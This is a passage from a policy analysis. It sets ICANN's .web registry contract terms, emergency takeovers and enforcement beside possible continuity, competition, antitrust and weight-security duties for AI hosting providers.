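| Answering lookups of .web names | No downtime | 4 hours of downtime in a week |
| Signing the answers so that computers can detect forgeries (DNSSEC) | Forms part of the lookup test | 4 hours of downtime in a week |
| Taking registrations and changes from registrars | At most 864 minutes of downtime, or 98 percent availability | 24 hours of downtime in a week |
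| Running the public directory of registration data, long known as Whois | At most 864 minutes of downtime, or 98 percent availability | 24 hours of downtime in a week |
| Depositing a backup copy of the database | One deposit a day | Missing or faulty deposits that the registry fails to correct |

The target for the lookup service is no downtime, and the service counts as available as long as two of its name servers are working. Each server may be down for up to 432 minutes a month. The registry can therefore meet the target by running plenty of servers in different places, which the agreement also requires.

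Planned maintenance counts as downtime, so Verisign has to keep the service running while it repairs individual machines. Meta's contract, by contrast, sets aside time for CoreWeave's maintenance. Verisign gets an exception for extraordinary events outside its control, but it must then make commercially reasonable efforts to restore the critical functions within 24 hours of the event's end and everything else within 48.

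ICANN's response becomes stronger as an outage gets longer. Service credits would make no sense here, because the registry pays ICANN. After 24 minutes of failed lookups in a week, which is 10 percent of the emergency threshold, ICANN's emergency staff contact the registry's and help to find the fault. At the full threshold of four hours, ICANN may replace the operator.

A registry whose lookups fail for two hours every week is far below its target but never reaches the emergency threshold. ICANN has to treat this as an ordinary breach, for which its remedies are slow.

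### Data and money for a replacement

A replacement operator needs a copy of the database and money to pay for the work. The agreement requires the registry to provide both in advance.

The copy comes from escrow, a deposit with a third party that releases it when agreed events occur. Verisign must send an independent escrow agent a full copy of the registration data every Sunday. On the other six days, it must send either a full copy or that day's changes. The agent has 24 hours to check each deposit and report the result to ICANN. This check matters because an untested backup may prove useless when someone needs it.

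ICANN can obtain the data within 24 hours if the contract ends, the registry becomes insolvent, ICANN declares an emergency or deposits keep failing. For example, if the agent reports a missing or faulty Sunday deposit, ICANN gives notice, and the registry has seven days to supply a good one.

The escrow contract must name ICANN as a third-party beneficiary, so ICANN can enforce it directly. If the registry stops paying the escrow agent, the agent must warn ICANN, which can pay the bill and reclaim the money later. This clause is useful because a company running out of cash may well stop paying for its backups first.

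The money comes from a "continued operations instrument", which is either cash in escrow or a letter of credit (a bank's irrevocable promise to pay). The money must cover the cost of the critical functions for three years if the contract ends within its first five years, and for one year if it ends in the sixth. The bank must give ICANN at least 30 days' warning before a letter of credit expires, and ICANN can draw the money if the registry hasn't arranged a replacement.

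ICANN evidently values this fund. In 2023 its board refused to exempt registries that companies run only for their own brands, because there would be "no fund to draw from" in an emergency, according to *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* on the trade news site Domain Incite.

But the registry only has to maintain the fund for six years. For .web, the duty ends in July 2032, four years before the contract's first term ends. After that, ICANN would have to pay for an emergency itself and then try to recover the cost from a company that might be bankrupt. Two of the three emergency takeovers that affected registrants came more than nine years after the registry signed its contract, though the six-year limit presumably reflects a belief that new registries are the most likely to fail.

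### Audits and site visits

Probes that check whether a server answers can't show whether a registry has a workable recovery plan or tests it once a year as the agreement requires. ICANN may therefore audit a registry up to twice a year and ask for the documents it needs to check compliance. It may also visit the registry's premises on ten days' notice. If the registry fails two audits in a row, ICANN can audit it every quarter.

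ICANN usually pays for the audits, which discourages it from ordering too many. The registry pays if the audit concerns a fee shortfall of more than 5 percent in a quarter, and in some cases if the registry has ties to a registrar.

The agreement also requires Verisign to tell ICANN immediately if it learns of insolvency proceedings, and to give 30 days' notice before it changes owners or hands a critical function to a subcontractor. ICANN can check the new company's finances, technical ability and background. ICANN can't undo a completed sale, but it can terminate the contract if it reasonably refused consent. The visible text of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lacks comparable audit and warning terms.

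### Fast takeover, slow termination

ICANN can replace a failing operator at once, but it usually needs an arbitrator or a court to find a breach before it can end the contract.

As soon as a registry reaches an emergency threshold, ICANN may appoint an emergency operator without a cure period or a hearing. This is a step-in right, meaning a right to temporarily take over a failing provider's operation or appoint someone else to do so. ICANN can change the root zone's records so that lookups go to the new operator's servers. The registry must hand over its data, and it can return once it pays the costs and shows that the failure won't happen again.

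This is much better for the bakery than if ICANN could only punish a registry by removing its ending from the root zone. Removal would take every customer's website offline, so ICANN would hardly ever carry out the threat.

ICANN keeps the registries for Canada, China and the United Kingdom on standby as emergency operators. It settled the terms with the Canadian registry, CIRA, in advance, so in an emergency the two only had to agree an activation order (ICANN, 2019). The operators provide only the five functions in the table. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* notes that they won't replace extras such as web hosting, and that the programme doesn't apply to some older domain endings.

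Termination for an ordinary breach takes much longer:

1. ICANN gives notice of the breach, and the registry has 30 days to correct it.
2. The two sides try mediation, which ends automatically after 90 days unless they extend it.
3. ICANN takes the case to arbitration in Los Angeles, where the hearing normally lasts a single day.
4. If the arbitrator finds a breach, the registry normally has another ten days to put it right.
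5. ICANN may then terminate.

If the registry resists throughout, these deadlines can total 130 days, not counting the arbitration. ICANN doesn't need an arbitrator in some other cases, such as when the registry files for bankruptcy or keeps employing an officer convicted of a felony.

It makes sense that an emergency takeover is faster than termination, because a takeover is temporary and is triggered by a number that ICANN's probes have measured. Termination can destroy a valuable business, and it usually depends on whether a breach was "fundamental and material". That is a matter of judgement, so it is reasonable for someone other than ICANN to decide. The exception is unpaid fees, where any breach is enough.

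Claims for money play only a small part in enforcement. The agreement generally limits Verisign's liability to the fees it paid ICANN over the previous 12 months. If .web had a million one-year registrations and renewals, those fees would be about $275,000, which is unlikely to deter a company of Verisign's size.

ICANN has two stronger remedies in arbitration. The first is an order that the registry perform its duties, which is easier to obtain because both sides agree that a breach could cause irreparable damage. Second, if the arbitrators find that a registry has repeatedly and wilfully committed serious breaches, they can award punitive damages or impose "operational sanctions", such as a temporary ban on selling new names. A sales ban is well designed because it cuts the registry's income without harming existing name holders.

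Once a registry's contract is over, ICANN decides whether to transfer the domain ending to a new registry. The old registry can propose a successor, or ICANN can invite bids. If the old registry held every name under that ending for its own use, ICANN generally needs its consent for a transfer.

### .wed, .desi and .nowruz

ICANN has used its emergency power on three endings that had customers, and Nominet, the British registry, took over all three.

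The first was .wed, owned by the American company Atgron. Domain Incite reports that Atgron charged couples about $50 a year for a wedding website's name, then $30,000 to renew after two years, so that other couples with the same names could use it. Only one registrar agreed to sell .wed names. By the end of 2017 there were 39 of them. At $50 each, they would bring in $1,950 a year, compared with ICANN's standard fixed fee of $25,000.

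Atgron hired CoCCA, a small "back-end" company in New Zealand, to run its servers, and that arrangement expired at the end of November 2017, according to *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017). Atgron then turned off the Whois directory for a week. According to Domain Incite, it did so on purpose, to trigger a takeover and keep its customers' names working. ICANN issued its *Notice of Breach of Registry Agreement* (2017) on 7 December and appointed the emergency operator the next day (ICANN, 2017).

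Ending the contract took almost three more years. After mediation, an arbitrator ruled on 16 September 2020 that Atgron hadn't paid its fees, and ICANN terminated the contract with effect from 5 October (ICANN, 2020). A Whois failure had caused the takeover, but ICANN terminated the contract over unpaid fees, possibly because they are easier to prove.

The second ending was .desi, for people with roots in the Indian subcontinent. Its operator, Desi Networks, told ICANN on 1 May 2023 that it wanted to end its contract, JD Supra reports. ICANN's *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-end Registry Operator Program* (2023), published that October, states that .desi had nearly 1,900 names and that the company had asked for the transfer. Although nothing had broken, the emergency operator let a small business leave without cutting off its customers.

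The move temporarily weakened security. To keep .desi names working, ICANN had to remove the digital signatures that protect lookups from forgery, and it planned to restore them afterwards. Arias (2023), in *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-end Registry Operator Program*, a notice to technical staff, called this the best option available.

The third was .nowruz, named after the Persian new year, which had about a dozen registered names. Its operator, Asia Green IT System of Istanbul, had fallen behind on its ICANN fees in 2019. It then seems to have stopped paying CoCCA, the back-end company that .wed had also used, and CoCCA switched off its services. The Whois outage passed the emergency threshold, and ICANN (2024) announced the takeover on 3 July 2024. Asia Green had four other endings with the same fault but no customers. *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* (Murphy, 2024) reported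 that ICANN left these alone at first but had taken them over by 12 July. This brought the total number of takeovers to seven.

This time the signatures stayed intact during the move. Nominet credits its close cooperation with ICANN and the outgoing provider. That is encouraging, but a provider that has collapsed or is in a dispute may not cooperate.

*Six more gTLDs shown the door, five may be auctioned* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ICANN and Asia Green reached a settlement in mediation, which Asia Green also broke. ICANN gave notice on 6 December 2024 and ended the .nowruz contract on 21 December (Weinstein, 2024, *Termination of the Registry Agreement for .nowruz*). The process took less than six months, perhaps because the broken settlement left little to dispute.

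### What the takeovers prove

These cases show that the contracts, backups and standby operators work together in practice, at least when the job is small and the old provider helps. The three endings had fewer than 2,000 names between them, compared with well over 100 million for Verisign's .com, and ICANN never gave failed lookups as its reason for a takeover. The cases therefore don't show how well an emergency operator could revive a large ending that had suddenly stopped working.

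ICANN has also declined to use the power. Downtime of the Whois service for .gdn, a Russian-run ending with about 11,000 names, passed the 24-hour threshold several times between 2018 and 2022. Domain Incite reports that ICANN sent breach notices in 2021 and 2022 and demanded a plan to prevent further outages, but had not taken over the ending. Its restraint may have been sensible, because websites keep working when Whois is down. The case also shows that the threshold permits ICANN to act but doesn't oblige it to.

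When the registrar AlpNames went out of business in 2019, ICANN made a larger transfer, moving some 350,000 of AlpNames's .gdn names to another registrar. This was easier because the registry's database and servers stayed where they were.

Breach notices alone often seem to be enough to make registries comply. ICANN had published 19 of them against registries by mid-2019, and Domain Incite found that in most cases the registry fixed the problem in time to keep its contract.

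ICANN has had much less success in finding permanent operators for failed domain endings. Its *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives a goal of resolving each emergency within 12 months if possible. Under ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021), .wed would go to the highest qualified bidder, and Atgron would receive whatever was left after costs and unpaid fees. ICANN hoped to finish by the end of that year, but Murphy found in January 2025 that nothing had come of the plan. IANA, the ICANN function that keeps the root zone's records, still listed Nominet's servers in its *Delegation Record for .DESI* in June 2026, and still had .nowruz in the emergency programme that September.

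Meanwhile, existing .desi names keep working and don't expire, but nobody can register a new one, according to *DESI transitioned to Nominet EBERO*, a notice from the domain name wholesaler OpenSRS. This is fine for existing websites, but it leaves no registry business for anyone to run. A contract can keep a service running for years after its owner has given up, but that doesn't guarantee another company will want to buy it.

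### Who checks ICANN?

A coordinator with this much power could abuse it, so the .web agreement requires ICANN to act openly and not to single out a registry without good reason. If ICANN breaks these promises, Verisign can take it to binding arbitration and ask the arbitrators to order it to comply. Damages are again limited to a year's fees.

Anyone without such a contract has a weaker remedy. A company that applies for a domain ending and loses can ask for an Independent Review Process, in which outside panellists decide whether ICANN followed its bylaws. Applicants must promise not to sue ICANN. Domain Incite reports that in 2023 ICANN's board refused to drop this requirement until it had approved other changes to the appeals process.

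Critics complain that a company can win a review without getting what it wanted. Sophia Bekele, whose company applied for .africa, makes this case in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Her company won its review, but a court later refused to hear its evidence against ICANN because the company had argued during the review that it had no other forum. Another applicant won its review over .inc, .llc and .llp and recovered $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications. Namecheap, a registrar, won on its complaints about transparency, but the contracts it had objected to stayed the same. Bekele puts the legal cost of a review in the millions of dollars.

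The .web contract has a similar history. Afilias, a rival applicant, announced that a review panel had found that ICANN treated it unfairly, but Verisign still has the contract. ICANN's board had heard about the complaints in November 2016 and put off a decision, but Afilias didn't learn of this until June 2020.

Charles Mok, a former chair of one of ICANN's regional user groups, replied to Bekele in the comments. He accepted that her examples were "no doubt true", but argued that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning, which AI governance had not. He also said he had never offered ICANN as a model for AI. He defends ICANN's openness fairly, but doesn't answer the complaint about remedies.

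A better answer is that a flawed process doesn't prove the loser deserved to win. If ICANN handles an application unfairly, the natural remedy is a new, fair decision, and the applicant may lose again. Not all of Bekele's cases support her point, either. The review over .persiangulf ended in January 2026 because the company that brought it had been dissolved in 2018, so there was no winner to compensate.

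Still, the criticism is largely right. A finding that ICANN broke its rules is little help to a company that has spent millions to get it, unless ICANN must then reconsider the decision within a fixed time. Registries have binding arbitration because they had bargaining power when they signed. Applicants had to accept ICANN's terms, and name holders like the bakery are not parties to the contract.

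## How does competition between hosts change what a contract should require?

The bakery that owns bakery.web can switch registrars and keep its name. Verisign's database records which registrar manages the name, so a transfer changes one entry and the bakery's customers don't notice. Registrars compete on price and support, but they all sell names from the same database.

Competing AI hosts mostly use their own equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave run separate data centres with different mixes of chips. A developer that moves from one to another has to copy its weights to new machines, adapt its software and test the result. Having separate equipment makes switching harder, but it also means one host can keep working when another fails.

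### Renting the network or building one

A similar distinction arose in telecoms when regulators opened the old telephone monopolies to competition. Under service-based competition, a new company rents the incumbent's lines and sells its own service over them, while under facilities-based competition it builds its own lines. *Infrastructure-Based Versus Service-Based* describes how European regulators disagreed about which to encourage first, after requiring incumbents to rent out the wires to customers' homes.

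Renting the incumbent's network lets a new company start cheaply and pushes prices down quickly. Building a network costs more at first but gives the company more freedom to improve it. Seo and colleagues (2008) compared the two in a mathematical model in which the incumbent moves first and the new company responds. In the model, society generally did better when the new company built its own network. The model includes profits and customers' savings but omits the benefit that matters most here, that a second network can carry traffic when the first one breaks.

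Incumbents can also charge low rent to keep rivals from building their own facilities. *Service-based vs. Facility-based competition in local access networks* (Bourreau and Dogan, 2004) argues that an incumbent may offer attractive terms for this reason, since a company that already earns money on rented lines gains less from laying its own. A cloud provider could do the same to a developer that was thinking of building data centres. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google may discourage it from building, although its shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation for why it agreed to them.

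In *A Fragile Foundation*, Blevins asks whether "facilities-based competition" is a coherent idea. One reason to doubt it is that a host can own some facilities and rent others. CoreWeave owns chips, leases some of its buildings and depends on others for electricity. The distinction between owned and rented facilities is still useful if one applies it to each component separately and asks which other hosts depend on that component.

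### What this changes in the contract

AI has no equivalent of ICANN's root zone, so a coordinator couldn't rely on the threat of exclusion alone.

The contract should also specify results more than equipment. Anthropic uses chips from four companies. A contract that prescribed one kind of chip or cooling system would favour the hosts that already had it and discourage better designs. A coordinator could instead require a host to answer a certain share of requests within a certain time, and leave the engineering to the host. This works less well for security. Nobody can measure a theft before it happens, so security terms will have to prescribe some precautions.

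A rival host can also serve as the backup. Only one company at a time can run the authoritative .web database, so ICANN keeps emergency operators on standby. But several hosts can run the same AI model at once. If a developer already splits its traffic between two hosts and one fails, an emergency takeover may only require sending more requests to the other. A contract should therefore let the developer keep a working copy of the model with a competing host.

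Each extra host gives thieves another copy of the weights to target. If each host has an independent 1 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen, using two hosts instead of one raises the developer's annual risk of theft to almost 2 percent. For a model that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, better continuity may not be worth the added risk.

Finally, price competition can reduce quality that customers can't see. Imagine two hosts that each spend $100 million a year, including $5 million on spare generators and security staff. If one drops the $5 million, it can charge about 5 percent less for a service that looks identical until the power fails. The other host then has to lose customers or make the same cut. A minimum standard for all hosts would protect careful ones from being undercut this way, so they have some reason to want it.

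Registrars have less room to do this, because lookups of bakery.web work the same way whichever registrar sold the name. Competition also often improves quality that customers *can* see. Hosts have good reason to compete on speed, for instance, so a coordinator can mostly leave speed to them and concentrate on problems customers can't see, such as untested backups.

### A closed model on a few clouds

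Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells the model partly through large cloud providers. They can't offer Claude without Anthropic's permission, which gives Anthropic a little of the power that ICANN gets from the root zone. In principle, Anthropic could require every host to accept the same security and continuity duties. An airline could then buy Claude through Amazon and keep Google as a backup.

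But these hosts also compete with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. SpaceX has the same conflict. Its prospectus, as quoted by Willison, states that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, where it also rents capacity to Anthropic.

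If a cooling failure there cut capacity by a third, SpaceX would have to choose between its own model and its customer's. A good contract would settle this in advance, for example by cutting everyone's capacity by the same proportion. Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, has argued for extending non-discrimination rules to AI infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*.

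Selling through several companies also makes safeguards uneven. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned that customer identity checks vary by access channel. A criminal can use whichever channel has the weakest checks, so strong checks at three hosts do little good if a fourth has almost none. For identity checks, every host has to meet the same minimum.

A second host does not help if the fault is in the model. If Anthropic released a faulty update to every host at once, Claude would fail on all of them, so the airline would need another developer's model as well as another host.

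### An open-weight model on many hosts

Customers of an open-weight model can often switch hosts with small changes to their software, so they already have much of the continuity that a contract would otherwise need to provide. The contract also doesn't need to guard against theft of the weights, which are already public. The host still has to protect customers' data and stop intruders from tampering with its copy of the model.

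Quality is the main problem, because hosts sell a model under the same name and compete largely on price. A host can save money by storing the weights as less precise numbers, which takes less memory but can make the answers worse. Tests that compare hosts can detect some of this, but a customer who sees only a name and a price may never suspect it. The contract should at least require the host to disclose which version of the model it runs and how the weights have been compressed.

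Unfortunately, a coordinator would have the least leverage in this market, where hosts are most tempted to cut quality.

| | .web names sold by registrars | Closed model on a few clouds | Open-weight model on many hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a seller | ICANN, through accreditation | The developer | Generally nobody |
| What a customer keeps after switching | The same name | The same model, if the new host offers it | The same model, though perhaps a compressed copy |
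| What a contract most needs to protect | The single shared database | The weights, and fair treatment by hosts that are also rivals | Honest description of the model, and customers' data |

### What rivals still share

Separate data centres can depend on the same supplier. Cloudflare's network delivers web pages from computers near their visitors, and about 20 percent of the world's websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 lasted about five and a half hours and affected ChatGPT and, reportedly, Claude.

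Cloudflare (2025) attributed the outage to a change in a database's permissions, which put extra entries into a file used to detect bots and doubled the file's size. OpenAI and Anthropic could have had trouble at the same time even if they used entirely different chips and buildings.

Shared network services can also be hard to spot. In February 2026 a Cloudflare cleanup program mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, causing a six-hour outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a finding that some affected companies might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source.

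A power failure in one place can affect many companies. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of Google's three data centre zones in London. A badly configured control system made the failure worse, and services were disrupted for about six hours. Haranas names HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the affected companies, so competing banks shared the same weak point.

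Cloud providers divide their regions into zones so that a fault in one should leave the others working, but a large enough event can take down more than one. In May lightning disturbed the power supply to cooling systems in Microsoft's West US 2 region, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two zones. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* reports that the incident lasted 22 hours and 6 minutes. For a customer who was offline throughout, the outage alone would reduce availability for the year to about 99.75 percent. Even copies in different countries can be too close together. In March drone strikes caused outages at Amazon's facilities in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

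Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips but rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, NDTV Profit reports. After a war or earthquake in Taiwan, machines that already work would keep running, but any host would find it hard to expand, so the remaining hosts might not have enough capacity to replace one that failed.

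### Why a third host may hardly help

Suppose an airline can use either of two hosts, and each is available 99.5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent of the time:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

If requests move instantly to whichever host works (perfect failover), the airline gets 99.9975 percent availability. That is about 13 minutes of downtime a year, compared with almost 44 hours for one host.

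Now suppose both hosts also depend on one network service, and a fault there takes both of them offline 0.1 percent of the time. The combined availability becomes:

0.999 × 0.999975 = 0.998975

The airline's service is available about 99.9 percent of the time, which means about nine hours of downtime a year. The shared fault is five times rarer than either host's own failures, but it makes the airline's downtime about 41 times longer.

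| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Two independent hosts | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two hosts with a shared fault | 99.8975% | 9.0 hours |
| Three hosts with the same shared fault | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |

Adding the third host saves only 13 minutes of downtime a year, while halving the shared fault would save more than four hours. A contract that simply required two hosts could waste a lot of money, because two hosts in the same building would satisfy it.

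A better clause would require each host to list the regions, power supplies and network services it relies on, and to report changes. Saboteurs and competitors would find such a list useful, so hosts might refuse to show theirs to each other. A coordinator could keep the lists confidential and tell customers only whether their chosen hosts overlap.

Assuming perfect failover is also optimistic. If two hosts each normally run at 80 percent of capacity and one fails, the other can handle only about 63 percent of the combined traffic. The contract would need to reserve spare capacity, which someone would have to pay for.

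### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT started failing within 80 minutes of each other on 3 September 2026. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's at 6:30. OpenAI traced its first problem to a routing error that began at about 7:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

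SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't said whether the Memphis failure was responsible.

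The two outages probably had a common cause, at least in part. The services failed within seven minutes of each other, Anthropic was a major customer of SpaceX, and the apology shows that other companies were affected. None of this is proof, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. Claude also recovered before Grok, though Anthropic could have moved work to its other hosts.

ChatGPT's failure looks more like a coincidence. OpenAI attributed it to a routing error, though ITPro reports that some people suggested users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, which would fit the timing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

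The cause of the outages made little difference that morning to a business that couldn't reach any of the three services, but it matters a great deal for what the business should do next. Using Claude or Grok as a backup for the other is a poor plan if they failed together because of Memphis, though it may still be a good one if they failed separately. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge the risk of a repeat unless providers explain the cause.

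Hosts and developers have little commercial reason to volunteer which component failed. A contract could require a host to tell its customers, and allow them to pass the information on to people who rely on their services.

### Would an ICANN for AI work?

Charles Mok and Sophia Bekele disagreed about how ICANN treats companies that challenge it, but Mok had started with a broader question in his CircleID essay, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. The essay argues that ICANN grew out of unusually favourable conditions, since the American government wanted to hand over the administration of the internet's key resources and the engineers who had built the network were ready to help design the new system.

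More importantly, each domain name has to lead to one place. This requires registries and registrars and lets them charge for every name, which gives ICANN a steady income. Mok points out that people wanted one internet, but hardly anyone wants one AI. Users want more choice, and many governments see a national AI industry as a way to protect their independence.

Mok later denied that he had offered ICANN as a model for AI. Bekele replied in the comments on CircleID with a LinkedIn post from July 2024 in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model". Mok seems to have changed his mind, and his later view is better argued.

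This argument is a strong reason not to expect an AI coordinator to have ICANN's power or income, but a much weaker reason not to borrow ICANN's contract terms. Outside measurement, tested backups and emergency operators are useful whether or not the service depends on a unique directory. Mok accepts that one can learn from an imperfect analogy, though the lesson he draws is to share power more widely, including with civil society.

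Bekele objects that ICANN's mission is narrow and technical, while AI affects jobs, elections and war. In *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, the CircleID article that prompted Mok's essay, Chris McElroy similarly asks whether one system could govern both a model's technical layer and its social uses. One system probably couldn't do both. But keeping weights safe and services running is also a fairly narrow job, and a hosting coordinator could do it without deciding what a model may say, so ICANN's limited mission is a reason to copy it here.

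Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for many connected institutions over a central one, because a network can keep working when one part fails. The argument has some merit for hosting, since a single coordinator could impose a bad rule on every host or come under the control of the largest ones. Separate coordinators could still share tests and definitions, but a host might then join whichever had the easiest rules.

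ICANN's position may weaken too. *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance*, also on CircleID, argues that AI companies are moving traffic onto private networks and bypassing the domain name system. That claim seems premature, since most people still reach chatbots through ordinary websites and apps. But it is a reason not to build a coordinator whose power depends on one technical bottleneck.

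### When rivals agree on terms

A coordinator's standard contract would apply to companies that compete with each other, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

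A current lawsuit shows how even cooperation on safety can raise this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies on behalf of other customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that an agreement to slow progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to "collective restraint".

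Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

The plaintiffs have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement. An agreement would be easier to prove with a coordinator's contract, because the hosts would have signed it, so the argument would be mostly about whether the terms were reasonable. A minimum security standard is easier to defend than a slowdown, because it improves the product and leaves each host free to sell as much as it likes. It could still raise prices or shut out small hosts that can't afford to comply.

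Antitrust officials seem open to this kind of cooperation but wary of special protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down for safety is ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. One of the two positions it offered them was close to Kanter's: no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine, narrow cooperation.

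The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Justice Department and the FTC were working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that this kind of uncertainty deters useful cooperation. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, and it would be sensible for a host to do so before signing a coordinator's contract.

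Existing antitrust protection covers only part of what a coordinator would do. A 2014 policy statement said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and warnings about a break-in fit that description. Mondaq cautions that the statement may not cover coordination on output or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the laws protecting joint research also offer only partial protection.

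Some ordinary hosting terms would need care. If rival hosts agreed to offer identical service credits, for example, they would be agreeing on part of the price. A backup arrangement might require them to reveal their spare capacity and what they would charge for it. An independent coordinator could set the required result and collect the sensitive figures itself, while each host negotiated its own prices and credits.

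Hosts that sign separately with the coordinator still face antitrust risk. If each host signs only on the understanding that its rivals will too, a court may treat all the contracts as one agreement among competitors. Letting AI hosts vote on changes to their contracts, as ICANN's registries do, would also be a problem, because they would be voting on each other's costs. The coordinator should probably consult the hosts about changes and leave the decision to a board they don't control.

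## What security duties could a contract impose, and how would they be checked?

ICANN's probes can detect an outage within minutes, but there is no similar way to detect the theft of a model's weights. A security contract therefore has to specify the precautions the host must take and give someone the right to check them.

### What the host must protect

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre's computers into four zones. One runs the models, one stores data, one handles requests from outside, and a management zone controls and monitors the other three.

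The weights are stored as files and held in the chips' memory while the model runs. The host can encrypt the files, but the chips need the unencrypted numbers to calculate an answer. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that methods for calculating on encrypted numbers can't yet handle AI services at full scale. The chips also have to process customers' data in readable form, such as a request from the airline's traveller to change a flight.

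Many hosts also rent parts of one machine to different customers, separating them with containers, which share an operating system, or virtual machines, which each have their own. Guo and Tomlinson warn of "breakout" attacks, in which someone escapes from a container or virtual machine and reaches the underlying machine or a neighbour's memory. A bare-metal customer such as OpenAI gets whole machines, but it may still share a network or storage system with other customers.

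The host's management systems need the most protection. The host uses them to restart machines, install software and decide who has access, so an intruder who controls them may reach every customer at once. Customers usually can't see these systems, so they depend on the contract and on outside tests.

The NIST draft leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and suppliers to separate work, but a contract has to cover them. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians probably spend a lot of time working on machines that hold valuable models.

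### Five levels of attacker

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added precautions |
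|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, encrypted transfers and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
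| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that protect weights in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network except when serving users; eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the cluster. That is enough for roughly 170,000 words a second, but a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy the weights. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit. Some of the experts thought this precaution extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

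They mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 precautions would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

RAND also said that its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a contract that promised only "SL3" would leave room for dispute about what SL3 requires.

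### How the levels have changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that a host could now use proven technology to build an SL5 data centre for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

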